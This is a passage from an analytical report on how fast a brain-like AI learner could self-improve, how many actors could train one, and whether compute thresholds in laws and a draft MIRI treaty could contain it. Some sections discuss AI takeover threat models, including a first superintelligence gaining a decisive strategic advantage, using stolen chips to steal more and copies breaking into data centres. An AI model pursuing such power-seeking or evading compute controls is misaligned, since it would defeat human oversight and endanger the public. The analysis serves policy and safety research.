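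Copying would save a lot of training even if the learners could not merge what they had learned, because only one copy would have to learn each profession. One could train as a chemist, another as a lawyer and a third as a chip designer, and the owner could then duplicate whichever was in demand. A single learner would take longer to learn all three, since it would have to study them in turn.

### AI research by the copies

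Filling the surplus hardware with copies is a one-time gain. After that, the workforce can grow only if somebody makes more chips or gets each copy to run on less compute. The copies could work on reducing the compute themselves. If they halved it, the same chips could run twice as many copies working on the next improvement, which might then come sooner.

Most inventions that help their own developers do not produce lasting acceleration. The first successful plain-paper photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959, saved researchers trips to the library. It presumably also helped Xerox's engineers design its successor, but the effect was tiny and soon faded. AI could also fail to produce lasting acceleration, though its initial effect would be much larger.

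Eth and Davidson explain the difference with a simple model in a paper for Forethought. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, the times fall to 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so some physical limit would have to end it first.

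The general condition uses a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so the time changes by this factor:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one. If the first doubling takes a month, the model gives these times:

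| r | Research needed for the next doubling | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | Twice as much | 30 days each |
| 3 | 1.26 times as much | 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

Even with r at 0.7, which makes the feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, starting from systems that can already do the work of AI researchers. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. His main reason was that human-level AI would increase the effort going into software more than tenfold, at a time when software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

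Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing improvements in software with the growth in the number of people working on it. Forethought collects several such estimates, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

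The estimate of r for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this relatively well-studied case does not settle whether r is above one. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort. Forethought raises its overall estimate to 1–4 because these measurements leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers the range to 0.5–2 to allow for hardware that no longer grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of an accelerating feedback loop at roughly even.

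#### Thinking competes with experiments

The correction for fixed hardware is the most disputed part of the estimate. All the historical improvements came while researchers were getting more computing power, which they used to run more and larger experiments. If those experiments produced the progress, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little.

Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the computation experiments need. If an improvement halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can do twice as many training runs. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or learn from smaller versions of it. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation.

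But small experiments may miss the most valuable ideas. As chips became more plentiful, researchers could look for improvements that worked only at the new scale. If hardware were fixed, those easy discoveries would run out. In an early version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the estimated gain in language models was 21,400-fold with growing training runs, but only 155-fold at a fixed, small scale. That is about 14 doublings compared with seven, so the same research effort would give roughly half the value of r. Forethought also halved its range, from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

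A brain-like learner changes this problem because a full-scale experiment would take little compute. At 10^24 FLOP per run, a cluster of 200,000 H100s could train about 2,500 human-level learners a year, if each run could be split perfectly across the chips. By comparison, a company that needs its whole cluster for months to train one language model can test very few ideas at full size.

Full-scale experiments would still be scarce compared with the number of researchers. Suppose the owner uses half the cluster to run 40,000 copies and the other half for about 1,250 training runs a year. Each copy would then get one run every 32 years, because training a new learner takes as much computation as a researcher uses in a lifetime of thought. If experiments were a hundredth of the size, each copy could run one about every four months.

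The owner of the surplus hardware would have to divide its computation between running copies of the AI to think about improvements and testing those improvements in experiments. Running many copies makes sense if careful thought can replace most experiments. But if every useful improvement requires many full-scale training runs, most of the copies would be waiting for results, and the owner would do better to run fewer of them. A more efficient algorithm would ease both demands equally if it reduced the computation needed for training as much as the computation needed to run the copies.

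#### How long each new version takes

Training time could slow the feedback loop even if computation were plentiful. Leading language models take months to train, and a system that improved every few days would be out of date long before its successor was ready. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, they could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still use the equivalent of ten times more computation.

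If a learner must have its experiences in order and can learn at most 80 times faster than a person, each new version will take about 140 days to reach adult level, however many chips its owner has. Doublings every few days would then be possible only if engineers could install improvements in copies that were already trained. Some changes might be easy to install, such as faster code for the same calculation. A new way of learning might require training again from the start, because the old system's memories could depend on the old method.

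Developers also need a way to tell whether a new version is better. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or go wrong if tests do not improve as quickly as the systems. A program can check a mathematical proof or measure the speed of software, but no such check exists for general intelligence beyond the human level. More copies could write and run more tests, though they might share the blind spots of the system they were testing.

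### Where the physical world sets the pace

Some experience takes a fixed amount of time. A learner can read a library or practise in a simulation at high speed, but it cannot find out in an afternoon whether a patient is still healthy five years after an operation. Surplus hardware could let many copies follow many patients at once, giving them more cases to learn from, but the first five-year result would come no sooner.

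This limit is also central to Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose which hypothesis to test, but doesn't shorten the test. His model treats intelligence as the share of occasions, s, on which an agent picks the best available hypothesis. On the other occasions it picks at random, and a share p of the available hypotheses is useful:

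chance that a test is useful = s + (1 − s) × p

If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, raising s from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the chance of a discovery from 19% to 91%, so discoveries come 4.8 times as often. If almost no hypotheses are useful, the increase approaches ninefold, the ratio between the two values of s. Greater intelligence cannot increase the rate of discovery any further in this model.

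Luuk also simulated agents that had to make discoveries in sequence, because some hypotheses became testable only after others were confirmed. An agent that always chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each test took 100.

The simulation illustrates the argument but provides little independent evidence for it. Luuk built the 100-fold difference in testing time into the model, so a difference of about that size was almost certain to come out. His agents also run one test at a time, whereas the owner of a large workforce could run many in parallel if it had the laboratories. Luuk replies that parallel work has limits because later discoveries build on earlier ones. That is plausible, but the limits will be more severe in some fields than in others, and he did not fit his model to data from real research.

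Some fields, such as drug development, need long tests. Chemists take days or weeks to make a new compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Better predictions could eliminate many failed candidates, saving a great deal of time and money, but a successful drug would still need a trial long enough to show its effects. In particle physics, theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but experimenters detected it only in 2012, after they had built a large enough machine.

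These delays mostly don't affect software and mathematics, as Luuk accepts. Genewein and colleagues cite recent cases in which AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checkable proofs, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. Research on learning algorithms is also largely free of these delays. Its experiments run on computers, so it is limited mainly by chip supply, training time and the quality of the tests.

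Once copies are using all the surplus hardware, the constraints on growth become physical again. Adding hardware then requires new chips, factories and power stations, which the copies can design much faster than anyone can build. If the software feedback loop is weak, growth will slow towards the pace of construction, as in Shulman and Sandberg's case of an AI that has to wait for hardware. If the loop is strong, the existing chips could become far more productive before the first new factory opens.

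For these reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology speeding up most, and high-energy physics and drug development less. They still think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Slow experiments need not prevent this, because researchers could choose them better and run more at once, but laboratories and industry would have to expand along with the number of digital researchers.

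People and institutions also cause delays. The United States drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. A company could avoid most such delays when improving software for its own use, but would face them when testing a drug on patients or building a power station.

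## How many actors could train such a system?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he thinks that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch once people have found and developed the new kind of AI. He contrasts this with the usual picture of about five giant companies with enormous data centres. He does not derive the number, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which would cost about $10,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Millions of people could raise that much money, so his figure is best read as a guess about how many would also have the skill and the desire.

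### What each level of compute would cost

The table shows that fewer actors could train such a system as the compute requirement grows. Its figures assume a three-month run on H100s that operate at 40% of their peak speed and share the work perfectly. The fourth column gives the number of runs that all 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 could do at once if they were used for nothing else.

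| FLOP needed | H100s for three months | Rental cost | Simultaneous runs on all AI chips | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | One, for a single month | $2,100 | 63 million | An individual |
| 10^22 | 3 | $21,000 | 6.3 million | A university group |
| 10^24 | 320 | $2.1 million | 63,000 | A start-up |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $210 million | 630 | A large firm |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | $2.1 billion | 63 | A handful of laboratories |

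A training run of 10^21 FLOP would not require a data centre. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, four RTX 4090 gaming cards could finish it in three months, and Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 of those cards by January 2023, mostly to individuals.

Several fairly small companies have already trained models on more than 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have each used between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. Buying 320 H100s would cost about $10 million at Colossus 2's price per chip, so a start-up would probably rent them.

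Far fewer actors could train a system that needed 10^26 FLOP. The only models publicly estimated to have used more than that are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Many large firms could pay the $210 million cost, but they would also need 32,000 linked chips for three months, and few cloud providers are likely to have that many idle. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy almost a third of Colossus 2 for three months.

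These numbers allow a rough test of Byrnes's claim. If 20,000 actors each used ten H100s for two weeks, they would need 1% of the world's AI chips. If each actor instead needed 10^24 FLOP, they would need about a third of the chips for three months, which is possible only if many of them take turns. At 10^26 FLOP each, the chips could support only 630 actors at a time. Tens of thousands of actors might therefore still be able to train such a system if Byrnes's estimate of training compute were 200 times too low, but not if it were 20,000 times too low.

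The price of computation is also uncertain. In early 2023, Byrnes noted that eight linked A100s cost less than $10 an hour to rent. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so the equivalent of one H100 cost roughly $4 an hour. More recently, a commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cost $200,000, which implies a price closer to $1. If costs fall as he expects, a run of 10^24 FLOP will cost $100,000 in five years, which many university groups could afford.

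### What a budget has to cover besides the run

The rental price covers one successful run by people who already know what to do. A group that had only a published description would need several attempts, plus smaller experiments to find settings that worked. A hundred experiments, each using a tenth of the compute of a full run, would cost as much as ten full runs, or $21 million if a full run takes 10^24 FLOP.

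An actor would also have to pay its staff. Ten engineers working for a year at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $3 million. That would pay for more than 140 full training runs at 10^22 FLOP, little more than one at 10^24, or a seventieth of one at 10^26. So at the lower levels of compute, most of the money would go on staff, and cheaper chips would add few new actors.

The learner also needs something to learn from. Byrnes's estimate of a couple of weeks assumes training is at least 100 times faster than a human upbringing, through faster processing, parallel experiences and less wasted time. Books and videos can be supplied at that pace, but human teachers and most robots are too slow, so developers may have to build simulated worlds.

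The newsletter Interconnects reports that the leading American language-model laboratories spend enormous sums on new training environments and datasets, and that companies close behind them, often in China, later buy the same material at a steep discount. Something similar could happen with a brain-like learner, with the first group paying to find out which experiences it needs and later groups paying less.

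Know-how is harder to buy than chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cautions that access to a lot of computing power does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at that scale is a difficult engineering problem that requires talented researchers. Much of the difficulty comes from splitting the work among more and more chips. A group that needed only three chips would avoid most of that difficulty, but it would still have to get an unfamiliar algorithm to work.

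Byrnes's hardware estimate assumes three years of improvements after the method becomes widely known, and he expects these improvements to take longer if only a few people are working in secret. Secrecy would therefore limit the number of actors both by keeping the method from outsiders and by delaying the improvements that would reduce the hardware it needs. Even if his claim is right, tens of thousands of actors could not all train a superintelligence in the week after the discovery.

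### How the method would spread

If training took only 10^24 FLOP, the number of actors able to train such a system would depend mainly on whether the discoverers published the method, somebody leaked it, or another group found it independently.

AI companies have become much more secretive. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that other developers now get the leading companies' new algorithms mostly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs.

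But the brain-like algorithm may not start out in a leading company. Byrnes thinks researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code will determine when AGI arrives. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he adds that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a start-up or university group could well find the method first. The group might then try to reach human level with the hardware it had, without first adapting the algorithm to a giant cluster and attracting investors. In that case, most of the method could be public before anybody saw a reason to hide it, and only the last few pieces would be secret.

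A simple method would be especially hard to keep secret. If 30 pages could explain the core of a brain-like learner, as one commenter thinks they could for language models, a single departing employee could leave knowing all of it. Byrnes expects a sudden arrival because he thinks the algorithm is simple, but that simplicity also makes it less likely that one group could keep the algorithm to itself for long. A public demonstration would help rivals too, even without technical details, by showing them that the search was worth funding.

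Byrnes sees one way secrecy could help. A group that was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret could use its lead to test each version carefully before building the next. He thinks this would slow the final approach to superintelligence by months at best, and he does not expect anyone to do it.

### How quickly followers catch up now

Open-weight language models give a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed and sell access to them.

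Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on its overall index of ability since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the lag at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that faults at the companies that host open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

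The lag between closed and open models has varied over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. But DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The second case is the better precedent for a brain-like learner because OpenAI had introduced a new training method without publishing it.

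Trailing developers have used much less computing power to catch up with the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

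The lag may well be different for a brain-like learner. Developers of open models can study a closed model's answers and train on them, and they already understand the type of network it uses. If Byrnes is right that the new AI would have no customers before it became superintelligent, outsiders would have no answers to study and might not even know there was something to copy. That could make the lag much longer than four months.

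Competitors could catch up sooner if training needed little compute. Zhipu and Moonshot have fewer chips than their American rivals, but that would hardly matter if a training run took ten H100s. Once the method leaked, the last stage of catching up might take only as long as the training itself.

The first group could also do much more with four months than a language-model company can. On the central estimate, the 320 H100s that trained the learner in three months could then run about 128 copies of it, which would do 43 years of thinking in four months. Byrnes estimates that the last stretch to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work. With 200,000 H100s, the copies would do about 27,000 years of thinking. Even if much of that thinking were wasted, a four-month lead could be decisive, although today's companies remain in close competition with lags of that length.

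### Large owners benefit from cheap training too

Pilz and colleagues describe what happens when the same amount of money buys more AI ability over time. Their model has two steps:

computation = f_h(money spent)

performance = f_a(computation)

Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms achieve higher performance with the same computation. Together they have an "access effect", which lets more actors reach a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They also have a "performance effect", which gives everyone who spends the same amount as before a better system.

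Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first, a mid-sized company reaches it after further improvements, and eventually an individual does. By then the biggest spender has a better system. In this model, dangerous abilities spread, but the biggest spenders have some time to prepare everyone else.

The leaders' advantage may be larger than the basic model implies, because they have increased their spending faster than others, they keep some of their improvements secret, and several of them design their own chips. But the advantage shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task brings little gain. A small lead can still bring large rewards where people compete directly, as in financial trading or a court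 case.

The model assumes gradual improvement, so its sequence might not hold for a brain-like algorithm. If the compute needed for human-level AI fell from 10^31 FLOP to 10^24 in one step, a start-up and a giant company that both had the algorithm would become able to train such a system at the same time. The giant would finish sooner only if extra chips made training faster. If the work could be divided perfectly among chips, training would take a few hours on the giant's 200,000 H100s and three months on the start-up's 320. But if a learner could go no faster than 80 times human speed, it could use only about 200 H100s, and both companies would need about 140 days.

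The giant company could still train a better system. With 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have 500 times as much computation as a start-up with 10^24. If each tenfold increase raised ability by 1.2 standard deviations, the slower of the two rates discussed earlier, its system would be ahead by about 3.2 standard deviations of human ability. That is roughly the distance between an average person and the best of 1,700 people. Nobody knows whether a brain-like learner would improve at that rate, but even if the company's system were no better, it could run hundreds of times as many copies as the start-up.

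If the first version were crude, the sequence that Pilz and colleagues describe would apply again. One of Byrnes's critics expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

### Whether the leaders would protect everyone else

A leader's advantage makes other people safer only if the leader uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a company whose advanced model finds weaknesses in software before weaker models can exploit them. A leader whose model was hardly better than other people's could still run many more copies of it to look for attacks.

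Byrnes replies that a small actor's absolute ability matters more than its ability relative to the leaders. He thinks one or a few AIs able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new deadly pathogen. A much cleverer AI elsewhere would not by itself prevent this. Pilz and colleagues partly agree, because they think biotechnology may favour attackers. Defenders with a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat worse model.

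Leaders might also fail to try. Byrnes compares the situation with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He thinks this research should be banned, but most clever people and powerful institutions are not working on the problem, and a few are making it worse. The comparison is a fair warning that people who can act may not, but it is weaker evidence about how a leader would behave after a serious attack, or if the leader saw small actors as a threat to its position.

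Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust a well-behaved AI enough to give it the powers it needs for defence. It might need access to private networks or messages, which Pilz and colleagues also recognise as a difficulty. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He thinks solving it may take extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI.

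That conclusion gives too little weight to the materials an attacker needs. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker whose AI had already worked out what to make. These measures would do little against an attack carried out entirely through software.

A leader may also be unable to control its own system. It could refuse to use the system, but it would then have no powerful AI for defence, and cheaper training would make it more likely that someone less careful will build and use a similar one.

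### One leader, a few or thousands

Even with low training costs, a single group could end up in control if it kept the algorithm secret, had no close rival and improved its system quickly enough to stop others from catching up. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could defeat or take over all its competitors if it chose to. He argues that an AI could use the power it gained to gain more, for example by using stolen chips to get better at stealing others. He can therefore believe that tens of thousands of actors *could* train such a system but that very few ever will. His expectation depends on rapid self-improvement or on the first system being far more capable than anything else. Delays in the physical world would give rivals more time.

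Only a few companies or governments would have such systems if training took 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, even if everyone knew the method. The number could also stay small if training took less computation but the method was secret and spread only among rich companies that hired one another's staff. More actors might be able to train one later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for language models, a requirement of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^24 in two years.

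Thousands of actors could train their own systems if training took 10^24 FLOP or less, somebody published or leaked the method, and the first owners did not stop the others. Byrnes predicts tens of thousands of actors, which would also require a method simple enough for small teams to use without the discoverers' help.

Expensive training would not necessarily keep the number of users small. Byrnes expects trained parameters to reach the dark web sooner or later, and adapting a stolen system takes far less computation than training one. If a copy needed no more computation than a brain, anyone with the parameters could run it on two or three H100s for about $7.50 an hour, even if training had cost $2 billion. If it needed 1,000 times as much computation as a brain for each second of thought, one copy would need 2,500 H100s and cost $7,500 an hour, and a thief would need a large company's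 budget to use it for long.

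## What could rules based on compute still do?

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models they cover. Developers can estimate it before a run begins, and so far the most capable models have also taken the most computation to train. If a human-level learner needed only 10^24 FLOP, training compute would no longer be a reliable sign of capability. The learner's training run would fall below the thresholds that trigger the strictest duties, and a start-up could pay for it.

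### Where the legal thresholds lie

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models at two levels. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document how the model works, publish a summary of the training data and follow a policy on copyright. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

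California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained on more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That December, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's text with SB 53's. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

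| Rule | Threshold | Duties that a 10^24 FLOP run would escape | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 | None | Type of output |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The Commission can designate a smaller model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | All | Revenue above $500 million for the risk plan |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | All | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |

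None of these thresholds prohibits a training run. A developer could legally finish training a brain-like learner that crossed all of them, but would have to disclose more about it.

The revenue test in the two American laws only narrows their reach. A company of any size is exempt if its model stays below 10^26 operations, and a start-up that exceeds that threshold still doesn't need a risk plan. European law is more flexible, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including how many users it has, how autonomously it works and how well it can learn new tasks, which closely describes a brain-like learner. But the Commission would first have to know that the model existed. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and Byrnes expects the developers of such a learner to keep early versions to themselves.

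Whether SB 53 covers a human-level learner also depends on how developers build it, because the law counts the original training together with any later modification. If a company added continual learning to a language model that had already taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the result would still be covered, however little computation the addition took. A learner trained from scratch would have no earlier computation to count.

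Regulators can lower a threshold as algorithms improve. The Commission can amend its own, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do the same for a worldwide limit on training. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years, so regulators would have time to adjust. They would have no time if a single discovery produced the same hundredfold saving. They could lower the limit in advance, but it would then cover many ordinary models that pose no unusual danger.

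### A treaty that reaches down to a lifetime

One draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate of the computation in a human lifetime. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model, which would apply to a company trying to add continual learning to a language model.

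Scher and colleagues' limit matches the computation in a human lifetime by coincidence. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The limit is slightly below the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The draft also limits hardware. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move them into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Scher and colleagues calculate how long such a cluster would take to reach each limit, assuming that it uses 8-bit numbers and runs at half its peak speed:

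16 H100s: 16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

time to 10^22 FLOP: 6.3 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 7 days

time to 10^24 FLOP: 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

The second figure would be about five years at the 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed assumed earlier in this report. Someone who hid a small cluster could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but would need years to reach the prohibited one.

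| Training run | FLOP | Position under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten H100s for two weeks, as Byrnes expects | 5 × 10^21 | Free of both limits |
| 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| One lifetime, central estimate | 10^24 | At the edge of the ban |
| One lifetime × 1,000 | 10^27 | Prohibited |

The treaty would therefore stop a learner as inefficient as Cotra's median estimate and would probably catch one that matched the brain. A learner that fit Byrnes's best guess would fall below both thresholds, using half the compute that requires approval and six fewer chips than the hardware limit.

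Lower limits would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They would consider reducing the limit from 16 chips to eight, which would cover Byrnes's ten H100s, but inspectors would probably struggle to find so few chips.

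Ordinary progress would also force the hardware limit down. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, inspectors must track clusters a third as large each year to keep the same assurance. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would reach home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. If the computation needed fell tenfold a year, that would take about two years.

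#### Limiting the number of copies

Control over large clusters would still matter after somebody had secretly trained a human-level learner with little compute. On the central estimate of the brain's computation, 16 H100s could run only about six copies at human speed, while the largest data centre could run 600,000. A treaty that kept large clusters under inspection could therefore still prevent whoever trained the learner from running the large number of copies that makes a fast takeoff likely.

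This protection is weaker than a ban on training. A few copies might be enough to design a pathogen or to improve the algorithm until each copy needed less hardware. They could also try to break into other people's data centres. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden use of a model from permitted use. Scher and colleagues say that is much harder than checking whether chips are training a new model, because training with the methods of 2025 needs far faster connections between chips than running a model does. If inspectors fitted slow cables, the chips could run a language model but not train one. A brain-like learner would make it harder to separate running from training, since it trains whenever it runs. Slow connections might not hinder it if each copy fitted on two or three chips.

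### Restricting research on algorithms

Limits on hardware will eventually fail if better algorithms keep reducing how much hardware people need, so the MIRI draft also restricts research. It covers methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop systems approaching superintelligence, which would include a brain-like learning algorithm. It also covers more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training across distant computers. An international body would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted.

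Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but defend them as necessary. Steady progress would bring dangerous training within reach of ordinary computers, and some advances come much faster than the average. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress, and a similar jump might come with little warning. A paradigm other than deep learning might also succeed. They expect any such paradigm to need far less computation, and concede that their agreement "would not be robust" to it.

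The draft would first restrict research related to present methods, then extend the ban to other paradigms if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to seem irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. If he is right, officials would have no reason to restrict it until it was almost too late. They could ban all research on general learning algorithms in advance, but that would affect many more people and rest on much weaker evidence.

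Enforcement is another problem. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research they want to stop, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs use only methods from an agreed list, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden work. These are sensible ways to watch people who train large language models, but they would be less effective if the discovery came from neuroscience or from a small laboratory that never asked for approval.

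Byrnes considers it unrealistic to police small experiments. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 1/250 of the compute at which the treaty begins to require approval. Governments do restrict knowledge in other fields. Since 1946, US law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone conceives them, but building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials that inspectors can track. A brain-like learner that ran on ten ordinary AI chips would require no comparable material.

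Tracking researchers and inspecting their work would also threaten liberty, because it would give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few company executives would concentrate power far more. That reply is persuasive only if the restrictions would prevent superintelligence. If small groups could evade them, society would be under surveillance without being protected from superintelligence.

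A partial restriction could still delay the discovery of the learning algorithm. Most researchers obey the law, journals and conferences would stop publishing forbidden methods, and investors would avoid companies that could not sell their product. Slowing the exchange of ideas could cause a considerable delay if the algorithm has many parts that different groups would have found, but the delay might be short if one person could complete the algorithm alone.

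### Would a pause make later progress faster?

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that hardware would keep improving during it. When the pause ended, companies could immediately train much larger models, and several years of progress might happen in a few months. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), that reaching AGI sooner was more likely to bring a slow takeoff because less surplus hardware would have built up.

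In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to have this effect. Somebody must suddenly lift or evade the limit, and progress must then largely catch up with where it would have been without it. If the limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, the surplus does no harm. If governments raise the limit gradually, progress can also be gradual.

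Catching up after a pause would take more than buying chips. Stein-Perlman points out that a run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better for a company that had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI products also bring in money, attract researchers and help with the research itself, and a pause would weaken all of these effects. He thinks the result would fall somewhere between full catch-up and progress resuming at its old rate, but does not know where.

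*Against “argument from overhang risk”* similarly argues that a pause would reduce demand for new chips, so manufacturers would invest less in designing and producing them. Fewer people would enter the field, and companies would build less of the software that large runs depend on. A pause would leave safety researchers with less time only if companies then used up the surplus computing power faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If the last stage before superintelligence would otherwise have taken only a couple of years, they would have to use up the surplus within months.

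One commenter disagrees and estimates what a three-year pause might release:

64 (better chips) × 64 (better algorithms) × 8 (higher spending) ≈ 32,000

For the first factor, the commenter assumes three new generations of Nvidia's gaming cards in three years, each four times as fast as the last. Recent generations have come about two years apart, so the factor is too high. The commenter also assumes that spending plans keep growing while nobody can carry them out. But the direction of the estimate is reasonable for a pause that covers only the largest training runs, since companies would still buy chips to serve customers and look for better algorithms.

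#### The search for a precedent

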